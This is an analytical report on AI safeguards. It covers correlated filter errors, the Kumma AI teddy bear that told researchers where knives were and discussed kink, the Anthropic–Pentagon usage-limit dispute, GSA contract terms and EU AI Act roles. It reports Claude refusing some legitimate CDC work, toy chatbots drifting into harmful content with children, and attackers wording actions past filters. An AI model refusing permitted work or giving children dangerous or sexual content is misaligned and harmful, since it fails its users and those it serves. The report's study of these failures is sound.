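Two judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When Yang paired one judge with the fixed rules, which missed 13.4% on their own, the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. On a stricter count, which treats a request for human review as a miss, the typical correlation between errors was 0.43 for two judges and 0.01 for a judge and the rules. With a correlation of 0.43, the hypothetical filters A and B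 would together miss about 14% of harmful requests instead of 6%.

Improving one layer can also fail to improve the combination. Yang added rules to the fixed set, which reduced the set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns caught a few of those missed actions, although it missed 86% of the actions on its own. A company that compared only the filters' individual scores would have dismissed the list and expected too much from the extra rules.

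Training data is one reason different filters miss the same cases. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found the same blind spot in filters trained on two public datasets with a similar imbalance. The blind spot was much weaker in filters whose developers had built their training data differently.

Some requests are also hard for any filter, such as a dangerous question that reads like one from a toxicologist. Yang estimated that this shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method.

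Filters such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are themselves adapted language models, so they may share errors common to language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A second filter from another company may therefore repeat more of the first one's errors than the buyer expects.

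A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Letting each filter block requests on its own makes use of that variety, because only one filter has to recognize a harmful request, but it also lets one filter's mistake block a harmless request.

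A single filter can make different errors when it checks different text. In Microsoft's test, the prompt check let through 16 of the 46 harmful answers and the answer check let through 30. Twelve passed both checks, compared with about 10 expected if the misses were independent. The two checks also rarely blocked the same harmless prompts, so together they wrongly blocked almost as many as their separate totals combined. The number of harmful answers is small, but the result suggests that a company can gain more from checking another part of the conversation than from checking the same prompt with a similar filter.

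### When misuse is rare

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that filters A and B block are harmless, even though the filters look reasonably accurate. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. The pair catches 94 of these if the filters' misses are independent and 80 if they overlap as much as possible. In the independent case, the pair also wrongly blocks 4.94% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 49,400, so only about one block in 530 is correct. If each block took a minute to review, the company would need more than 800 hours of staff time to find the 94 harmful requests.

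If h is the share of requests that are harmful, the share of blocks that are correct is

h(1 − M) / [h(1 − M) + (1 − h)F]

In this example, the wrongful-block rate would have to fall below 0.01% for even half of the blocks to be correct. Catching all 100 harmful requests would barely change the result, because false alarms far outnumber them.

The same effect appears in real traffic. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of use. Azure's filter, checking both prompts and answers, wrongly blocked 0.118% of them, about a fortieth of the rate in the invented example. Even so, about 178 of its 224 blocks, or four in five, were of harmless prompts.

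Removing the prompt check cut wrongful blocks by 38, to about 140, while the number of harmful answers shown rose only from about 118 to 120. Privacy rules prevented people from reading the conversations, so these figures depend on automatic labels that nobody checked. A difference of two harmful answers could easily be a labelling error. The drop in wrongful blocks is larger, and it agrees with the human-labelled test.

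Because misuse is rare, closing an account after one flag would mostly punish innocent customers. A pattern of flags, which Microsoft's abuse monitoring looks for, is better evidence, but wrongful flags also tend to repeat. A toxicologist, for example, may be flagged repeatedly for asking alarming questions as part of ordinary work.

The company could instead block a request only when both filters flag it. If their errors are independent, A and B would wrongly block just 0.06% of harmless requests, or about 600 in the example, but they would catch only 56 of the 100 harmful ones. This might suit a service where the worst likely outcome is an offensive joke, but it would be a poor choice for one that could help someone make a weapon.

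### When another layer makes a service safer

If everything else stays the same, adding a filter that can only block cannot increase the number of harmful answers that users see. It may not reduce that number either, and it can prevent people from getting useful answers.

Filters sometimes block answers that would have helped keep users safe. When Li and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of Llama 3.1, unsafe answers to harmful medical queries fell from 1.6% to 0.1%, but the model's score for safe and helpful answers also fell, from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100. The unfiltered model usually declined the dangerous part of a request and offered safe guidance, whereas almost everyone got a standard refusal once the filter was added. Someone asking about an overdose could therefore miss advice to call a doctor. A company can reduce this harm by writing a better message for blocked requests, with emergency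 contacts where relevant.

The tests also provide little evidence about determined attackers. Yang did not test attackers who adapt to the checks, and warns that someone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a test set from subject areas they were not written for, even though nobody was trying to evade them. Two layers that fail independently on ordinary text may fail together when someone searches for wording that passes both.

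Another layer is most likely to help when it covers a known gap in the model, rarely blocks harmless requests, and either works differently from the existing checks or examines different text. A company can test this on its own traffic by counting the harmful answers that only the new layer stops and the harmless requests that only the new layer blocks. In the invented example, if A and B make errors independently, adding B to A stops 14 more harmful requests and about 29,400 more harmless ones, or 2,100 for each harmful request. In Microsoft's replay, the extra check on prompts blocked about 19 harmless prompts for each harmful answer it stopped. A company might reject a ratio of 19 if the harmful answers are mostly insults, but accept 2,100 if one of the harmful requests could help someone build a biological weapon.

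## A talking toy built on an OpenAI model

Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore-based integrator FoloToy, holds conversations by sending the user's words to an AI model over the internet. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, had told the group's researchers where to find knives and discussed sexual fetishes with them. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later. The bear was back on sale within about two weeks, and it is still unclear which model it used then.

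### How PIRG tested the toys

For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, PIRG's annual toy safety report, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys that cost less than $200 each. They were Kumma; Miko 3, a small robot; Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model; and Robot MINI, which couldn't hold an internet connection long enough for a full test.

The researchers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also asked about sex, drugs and violence, sometimes at the start of a conversation and sometimes later in conversations that lasted ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on the rocket and the robot, but Kumma had no age setting.

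Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to avoid talking about sex, drugs and violence or to refer the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. Kumma was less careful about household dangers. Running its default model, GPT-4o, it told the researchers that knives might be in a kitchen drawer or knife block and advised asking an adult for help. It also told them where to find pills, matches and plastic bags.

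Kumma's limits weakened in longer conversations. In one, after discussing the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, a researcher mentioned "kink". Kumma described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In others, it gave graphic sexual explanations and introduced scenarios that the researcher had not mentioned. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows.

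The other two toys did better in long conversations. The rocket kept refusing certain topics. Miko 3 remembered little or nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it a duller companion but also made its conversations less likely to drift.

Kumma gave its worst safety advice, a step-by-step explanation of how to light a match, after the researchers switched the bear to a model from the French company Mistral. Some press accounts wrongly blamed GPT-4o. FoloToy let customers choose the model on its website, so even perfect safeguards from OpenAI would have covered only some of Kumma's answers.

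PIRG consulted experts in developmental psychology but did not test the toys with children. It describes the answers as a sample because the toys did not always answer the same question in the same way. It also accepts that a child is unlikely to bring up kink. A small child could easily ask about knives, so that answer is better evidence of everyday risk. The sexual conversations show how few safeguards remained once an unsuitable topic had come up.

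### Why a model for adults can be unsafe for small children

An adult who asks where the knives are probably wants to cook, but a three-year-old who gets the same answer may go and pick one up. Telling a child that young to ask a grown-up first is weak protection. An ordinary content filter would probably not block the answer, because directions to a kitchen drawer are not hateful, sexual or violent and do not encourage self-harm. Even Kumma's first explanation of kink stressed trust and consent, which is sensible advice for adults.

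The model also can't identify who is speaking unless the integrator's software supplies that information. FoloToy let parents enter background about their child, but the researchers found no sign that Kumma used it.

Young children may also trust a toy more than an adult would trust a chatbot. In CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media explained that children of five and under engage in "magical thinking". Torney considers this healthy with ordinary toys, but says that an AI toy's responses misrepresent what a real interaction is like. *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), by the child advocacy group Fairplay, warns that children may come to trust such a toy as they trust their caregivers.

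Common Sense Media (2026) tested three toys that had safeguards designed for children and still judged 27% of their answers unsuitable for children. That share depends on what the testers asked, so the rate in normal play may differ.

### What OpenAI supplied and what FoloToy had to add

OpenAI supplied a general-purpose model, trained to refuse some requests, and a usage policy. The policy requires companies that build on its models to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to graphic sexual, violent or self-harm content. OpenAI told PIRG that it also offers companies tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG could not establish whether toymakers had to use the tools. One of the tools, OpenAI's moderation classifier, did poorly in the RealHarm test, so using it might not have been enough.

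FoloToy was responsible for all the safeguards specific to children. It needed to narrow the range of topics, keep the bear from discussing household dangers, and make both restrictions last through an hour of play. Among its competitors, Miko let parents block up to 15 words or phrases and Curio gave them full transcripts, while FoloToy gave parents no record of their child's conversations with the bear. None of the three companies alerted parents when a worrying subject came up, and Miko 3 told the user where to find matches even with the user's age set to five.

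PIRG could not confirm which models Curio used, but Curio names OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so its rocket may also have used an OpenAI model. If it did, much of the difference between the rocket and the bear came from what each integrator had added.

There is no sign that anyone outside FoloToy checked Kumma's conversations before it went on sale. US law requires independent testing of children's products, but the tests Murray and colleagues describe cover physical hazards such as lead, small parts and sharp edges. FoloToy sold the bear through its own website, so no retailer examined it either.

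Outsiders also know little about the checks toymakers do themselves. Fairplay (2026) reports that two US senators wrote to FoloToy and five other toymakers in December 2025 to ask about their safeguards. Fairplay then urged the companies to publish their answers and be more open about how they test their products.

### The suspension and Kumma's return

OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies but did not disclose the terms. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and began a safety audit. According to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, FoloToy said the audit would cover the model's safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children.

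FoloToy later announced that it had completed the audit, strengthened its content moderation and child-safety measures, and added safety rules through its cloud system. It then gradually resumed sales. Malay Mail (2025) reported that FoloToy's website listed Kumma for sale at the original price on 27 November.

FoloToy described its changes only in broad terms, so outsiders had to test the bear to find out what was different. In December PIRG reported that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kink, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (2025). This is good evidence that FoloToy had fixed the failures that made the news, but weaker evidence about other subjects, because a company can block a few well-known questions without making the toy safer in general.

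A different model may also explain the improvement. After sales resumed, Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's customer website and concluded that the suspension seemed to be over. Gizmodo's *AI teddy bear that talked fetishes and knives is back* found that FoloToy still advertised its toys as "powered by GPT-4o". AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, Kumma now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

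In March 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that it had not restored the company's access. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that the claim may have been false, or that FoloToy may have opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller or a gateway, where OpenAI might not recognise a toymaker it had suspended, though there is no direct evidence of this.

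FoloToy responded quickly to the suspension, although the bad publicity may have mattered as much as the loss of access. Suspension has clear limits as a remedy. FoloToy already offered models from other developers, so it could keep its toys talking without OpenAI. OpenAI's own monitoring had apparently not led it to act before PIRG published its findings, and by then customers had the bear at home. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the report, called the removal of a single product "far from a systemic fix", as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*.

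A model developer also has to know which company to suspend. OpenAI told Ars Technica that it knew of no relationship with Alilo, whose talking bunny was still giving sexually explicit answers a year after the Kumma report.

### Access without vetting

In March 2026 PIRG published an investigation of how easily a toymaker can get access to an AI model. Its researchers signed up as developers with several AI companies. Landymore reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors.

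The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in less than 15 minutes each, so Anthropic's question didn't stop them. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* found that Anthropic has additional rules for organisations whose products serve minors, but that people who signed up as individuals never saw them.

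PIRG also found more than 20 toys online described as using OpenAI's models and five described as using Google's. Google forbids developers to use its models in products aimed at under-18s, so those five toys would break its terms if the claims were true. Some of the claims are doubtful because toymakers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or said they used both companies' models.

OpenAI replied that every developer must follow its strict policies on minors, that it acts against those who don't, and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm. Anthropic said that developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users they are talking to an AI. There is a good argument for leaving much of the safety work to integrators. FoloToy knew it was making a teddy bear and could ask parents how old their child was, whereas OpenAI received text that might have come from anyone. A model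 developer with a great many customers would also struggle to test every product they build.

Cross replied that it makes little sense for companies without child-safe chatbots of their own to let "anyone with a credit card" build one for children. OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, yet it let toymakers build on them. In a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators asked why OpenAI had agreed to work with the toy company Mattel when it warns that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

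The critics are right that a policy offers little protection if nobody checks whether a customer can follow it. FoloToy knew who its users were and still sold a bear without an age setting. Questions at sign-up would give the developer a list of products for children, which Cross said was the least she would want in its position. The developer could then ask the companies selling them for test results before granting full access, or watch their traffic more closely. This would take far less work than vetting every customer. The questions would not stop a company that lies, but a false answer would give the developer a clear reason to close the account.

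### Toys on sale in late 2026

The same failures still appeared a year later. PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Two of them, Alilo's bunny and the GoLabs AI Panda, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. The $120 panda listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters also became less reliable as conversations went on.

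Some toys have no identifiable integrator to hold responsible. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, describes a plush toy for three-year-olds whose maker nobody could identify. When asked a question about sex, the toy replied with a message for someone in a self-harm crisis.

Retailers can check such toys even when the maker is unknown. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing safety checks for those it would sell in future. Unlike a model's developer, a retailer can test the finished toy with the integrator's safeguards in place. But an integrator can change the model or the safety rules after the sale, as FoloToy did through its cloud system, so a toy that passes Amazon's checks may later behave differently.

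## The US government's contract terms for AI resellers

PIRG wanted developers and toymakers to restrict AI models more tightly, while parts of the US government have complained that the restrictions are too tight. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for anything lawful, Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal work. Meanwhile the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the government, was drafting standard terms for buying AI, which it revised twice and adopted that autumn. Resellers and integrators sign contracts with both the agency and the developer, so they can end up promising one side what the other forbids.

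### How Claude reached the Pentagon

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, mostly without dealing with Anthropic directly. In November 2024 Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and companies, announced that it would offer Claude to these agencies on AWS's cloud. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. It accessed them through what the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, calls "partner platforms".

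The partners agreed to a special version of Anthropic's usage policy. It allowed work that the commercial policy restricted, such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that kill without human control).

Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically. Claude Gov's monitoring gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or directly observe how the Pentagon used the model. This put an integrator like Palantir in an awkward position, because it had accepted limits on behalf of a customer whose secret work Anthropic could not inspect.

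Claude could still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the solution, but the episode shows why a government buyer might worry about refusals in legitimate work.

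### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage limits and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but not the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, including contracts with the intermediaries through which the department buys some of its AI.

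Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with a senior Pentagon official for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it, a contradiction that later counted against the government in court.

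Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. For an integrator with both military and civilian customers, the ban covered civilian work as well as Pentagon systems.

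### Two courts and two answers

The government relied on two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March, and on 27 August she issued a final judgment in its favour on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the first law. The government had originally based its assessment on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after delivery. By August it had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

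The appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained". On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

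The two courts focused on different dangers. Lin was mainly concerned with sabotage, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic would or could tamper with a model it had delivered. The appeals court accepted that a model could be a risk because it might refuse a task during an operation, even if its developer had disclosed its limits. Under that reasoning, almost any safeguard that a customer has not agreed to could count as a supply chain risk.

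The two rulings together seem to leave integrators with a narrower ban than Hegseth announced. A defence contractor may use Claude in unrelated business, but not in Pentagon work that the surviving designation covers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from subcontracting to the company.

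On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive.

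A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September, before the outcome was known, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified work to other models within weeks. Even if Anthropic wins, integrators may have replaced Claude by then and have little reason to switch back.

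### OpenAI's different arrangement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement at the end of February 2026. By OpenAI's account, the contract lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the safeguards around those models. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons.

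This gives OpenAI technical control that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. The Pentagon cannot simply ignore OpenAI's classifiers if they block a request, whereas Anthropic's written prohibitions depended on other people obeying them. The arrangement could still lead to the same dispute, because a contract that allows all lawful purposes doesn't settle what happens when the safeguards block a lawful request. OpenAI's discretion is also useful only if the company can exercise it without losing the customer.

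OpenAI's arrangement would also be hard to copy through a reseller. OpenAI can promise to run its own safeguards because it operates the service. If an intermediary runs the model on its own or the government's computers, the developer has to rely on the model's training and on whatever safeguards the intermediary agrees to install.

### GSA's clause, from March to October

GSA proposed its clause, numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026, a week after the Anthropic deadline. Agencies buy many commercial products through contracts that GSA has negotiated in advance, and the seller is often a reseller. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines "Contractor" as the company with the direct contract. If an agency buys a model from a reseller, the reseller is the contractor, even though another company trained the model.

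The March draft would have licensed the government to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also restricted refusals based on a company's discretionary policies rather than the law. *AI for Government* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that the clause would override the seller's other terms on AI, including commercial licences. A usage policy like Anthropic's would have conflicted directly with the clause.

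GSA extended the comment period and published a heavily revised draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the new version pulled back from the sweeping licence and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could end a contract for cause. More than 75 comments followed. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

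At the end of September GSA adopted a further revision as a "class deviation", which lets an agency apply new terms before it completes formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it sooner and could add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a November update of its main purchasing contracts. The wording could still change during the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

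### What the final clause asks of a reseller

The clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature (such as a chatbot built on Claude), and government data goes into or comes out of it. It does not apply to a contractor's private use of AI, such as a reseller using Claude to draft its invoices.

**Responsibility for other companies.** The prime contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause. It must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft would have required "due diligence" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final version passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The June draft covered more companies, including developers and others throughout the supply chain who might not be party to the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and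 Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

This change follows an argument by the chipmaker Nvidia that obligations should follow the data and not "the model's authorship". It makes sense for data protection but could leave a gap for usage policies. Suppose a reseller supplies Claude through Bedrock, where AWS runs the service and says it does not share customers' content with developers. AWS would handle the government's data and have to accept the clause, but Anthropic, which writes the usage policy, might not have to. On Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic operates Claude itself, the clause would be more likely to apply to Anthropic.

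**Data.** The June draft gave the government ownership of its data and of custom work, and prohibited companies from training models on government data. The final clause also protects "Government Usage Context", which covers records created by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works. Records can qualify as a group even if none reveals anything alone. For example, a single question about flights to a city may reveal nothing, but a month of them could suggest an investigation there.

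Developers look for misuse in exactly these patterns. The clause lets companies that provide services such as security or maintenance have government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A developer might argue that abuse monitoring is a security service, but an agency could answer that its contract does not require anyone to watch for misuse by its own staff. A reseller offering a model with compulsory data retention would need to settle this before signing the contract. The problem did not arise with Claude Gov because Anthropic could not see its risk scores.

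A contractor must tell the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract, within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. It must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that increases bias in the model's answers, weakens its safety guardrails or makes it perform worse. Both duties depend on information the reseller may not have. If the developer changes a model without notice, a small reseller is unlikely to test the new version well enough to detect the difference.

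In the second notice, GSA asks to be told when guardrails get weaker, which suggests that the government doesn't simply want fewer safeguards. In its earlier draft, GSA objected to refusals that a company had chosen for policy reasons. It could object to those and still want a model that resists attackers and doesn't leak data.

The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most of the language about these principles from its terms and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and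 a reseller would have to get these from the developer.

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, greeted the removal with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more cautious. He thought officials could still use the vaguer wording to put political pressure on a company, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, including terms a user accepts by clicking a button. How much this affects refusals depends on what the clause requires. Will's account of the final version mentions neither the licence for any lawful purpose nor a limit on refusals. If both have been dropped, a developer's ban on surveillance may not conflict with GSA's clause,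 and an agency that wants a promise about refusals has to ask for one separately. Hegseth's January order tells Pentagon officials to do much the same.

### When a reseller promises what the developer forbids

Suppose a reseller signs a $2 million order with an agency and promises that the model will not refuse any lawful request. The reseller's contract with the developer forbids mass surveillance of Americans. The agency has bought location records from a data broker and wants the model to work out where every resident of a city sleeps, works and worships. Assume this is legal. The reseller can respond in several ways.

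| What happens | Promise to the agency | Developer's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller passes on the request and the model answers | Kept | Broken |
| The reseller passes on the request and the model refuses | Broken | Probably broken, if the policy covers attempts |
| The reseller blocks the request | Broken | Kept |
| The reseller uses another developer's model that permits the work | Kept, if the order allows a substitute | Kept |

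If the reseller passes on the request, the developer may suspend the reseller's account. Any other customers who share that account would also lose the model, and the reseller would be breaking its promises to them too.

If the reseller blocks the request, the agency can end the order for cause. GSA's clause would cap the reseller's liability for the cost of removing the system at 25% of the order, or $500,000 in this case. Beyond the capped amount, the reseller would lose the remaining income, and a termination for cause could hurt its chances of winning other government work.

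Even if GSA's clause did require the model to accept all lawful requests, its override would not protect the reseller from the developer. The override could strengthen the agency's claim by stopping the reseller from using the developer's terms as an excuse, but it could not cancel the reseller's contract with a developer that never agreed to the clause.

The reseller also has a reason to favour the agency over the developer, because the agency notices at once when a request fails, while a developer that can't see the traffic may never learn that someone broke its policy. The written limit is therefore weakest on classified systems, where the most serious uses are likely.

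Switching models could be difficult because the agency may have approved only the original model for its data. If the substitute has weaker guardrails, the reseller may also have to report the change within seven days. It would be better to deal with the conflict before signing, either by listing the developer's prohibitions as exceptions to the reseller's promise or by getting written permission for the agency's planned uses. An agency that insists on no exceptions would then know it has to choose another model.

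### Who should decide what a model may be used for

The government's case rests on authority and reliability. Voters, Congress and the courts can hold the military to account, but they have no similar control over a software supplier. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work and that a dispute about the meaning of "mass surveillance" won't arise partway through.

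In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell also said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have restricted little that the Pentagon wanted to do. The dispute was over who would decide the unclear cases, and whether a private company could hold what Hegseth called a "veto".

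Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. A developer is well placed to make this technical judgement, which could change as models improve. Anthropic objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things "that existing law was not written to address". Each record about a person may be legal to buy, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine millions of them. A promise to obey the law offers little protection if the law does not cover such uses, but under this argument a company would fill a gap that legislators could fill themselves.

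Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This weakens the government's reliability argument for the wider ban. A customer that knows about a limit in advance can avoid the risk by choosing a different model, without stopping its contractors from using the first one in civilian work.

Intermediaries have a narrower complaint, which would remain whichever side won. Their contracts make them responsible for the model, the developer's policy and the agency's use of the answers, but they cannot retrain the model, waive the policy or control that use. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, told GSA that the duties to be passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. The developer may have no contract with the reseller and may not know that the reseller is using its model.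 The final clause helps by limiting these duties to companies that handle government data. However, fully open models are exempt from the foreign-control rules and open-weight models are not, so a reseller that offers an open-weight model still has to establish who controls its developer.

Large integrators have more ways to protect themselves. A company of Palantir's size can negotiate a special usage policy with a developer and build a product that lets it swap one model for another. A small reseller usually has to accept both the developer's standard terms and the government's standard clause, and would have to turn down the sale if the two conflicted.

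## Duties of resellers and integrators under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives each company duties according to its role, whereas GSA's clause makes the company that signs the government contract responsible for carrying it out. Under the Act, a developer is responsible for its model and an integrator for the product it builds, while a reseller that only passes on access to a model may have no duties. Adding or removing a content filter almost never makes an intermediary responsible for the model. Putting a new name on a "high-risk" product, such as software that ranks job applicants, can make the seller responsible for the whole product, but in July 2026 the EU postponed those rules until at least December 2027.

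### The Act's roles

The Act separates AI models from AI systems, which are the working products built on them. GPT-4o is a model, for example, and the software that made the Kumma bear talk was a system. The official definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, include these roles:

- The provider of a model develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.
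- The provider of a system does the same with a system, or puts one into service for its own use. If the system contains an AI model, the company is also a "downstream provider".
- An importer is based in the EU and places on the market a system that carries the name of a company outside the EU.
- A distributor is any other company in the supply chain that makes a system available in the EU.
- A deployer uses a system in its work.

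A company with several roles has to meet the duties of each.

These definitions of importer and distributor cover only AI systems. The same article defines "provider" and "making available on the market" for both systems and models, so the omission of models here does not look like an oversight. The law firm Freshfields also concludes that the importer and distributor roles do not apply to general-purpose models.

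### Selling access to a bare model

Suppose a French software company buys access to an American developer's model through AWS's Bedrock service. AWS supplies the model on the EU market but did not develop it, so AWS is not the provider. AWS is not an importer or a distributor either, because the Act defines those roles only for AI systems, and AWS is selling a model. The Act therefore does not require AWS to check whether the developer has met its duties. If the developer has not, the Commission can order the developer to withdraw the model, and AWS would no longer be able to sell it, even though AWS had not broken the Act.

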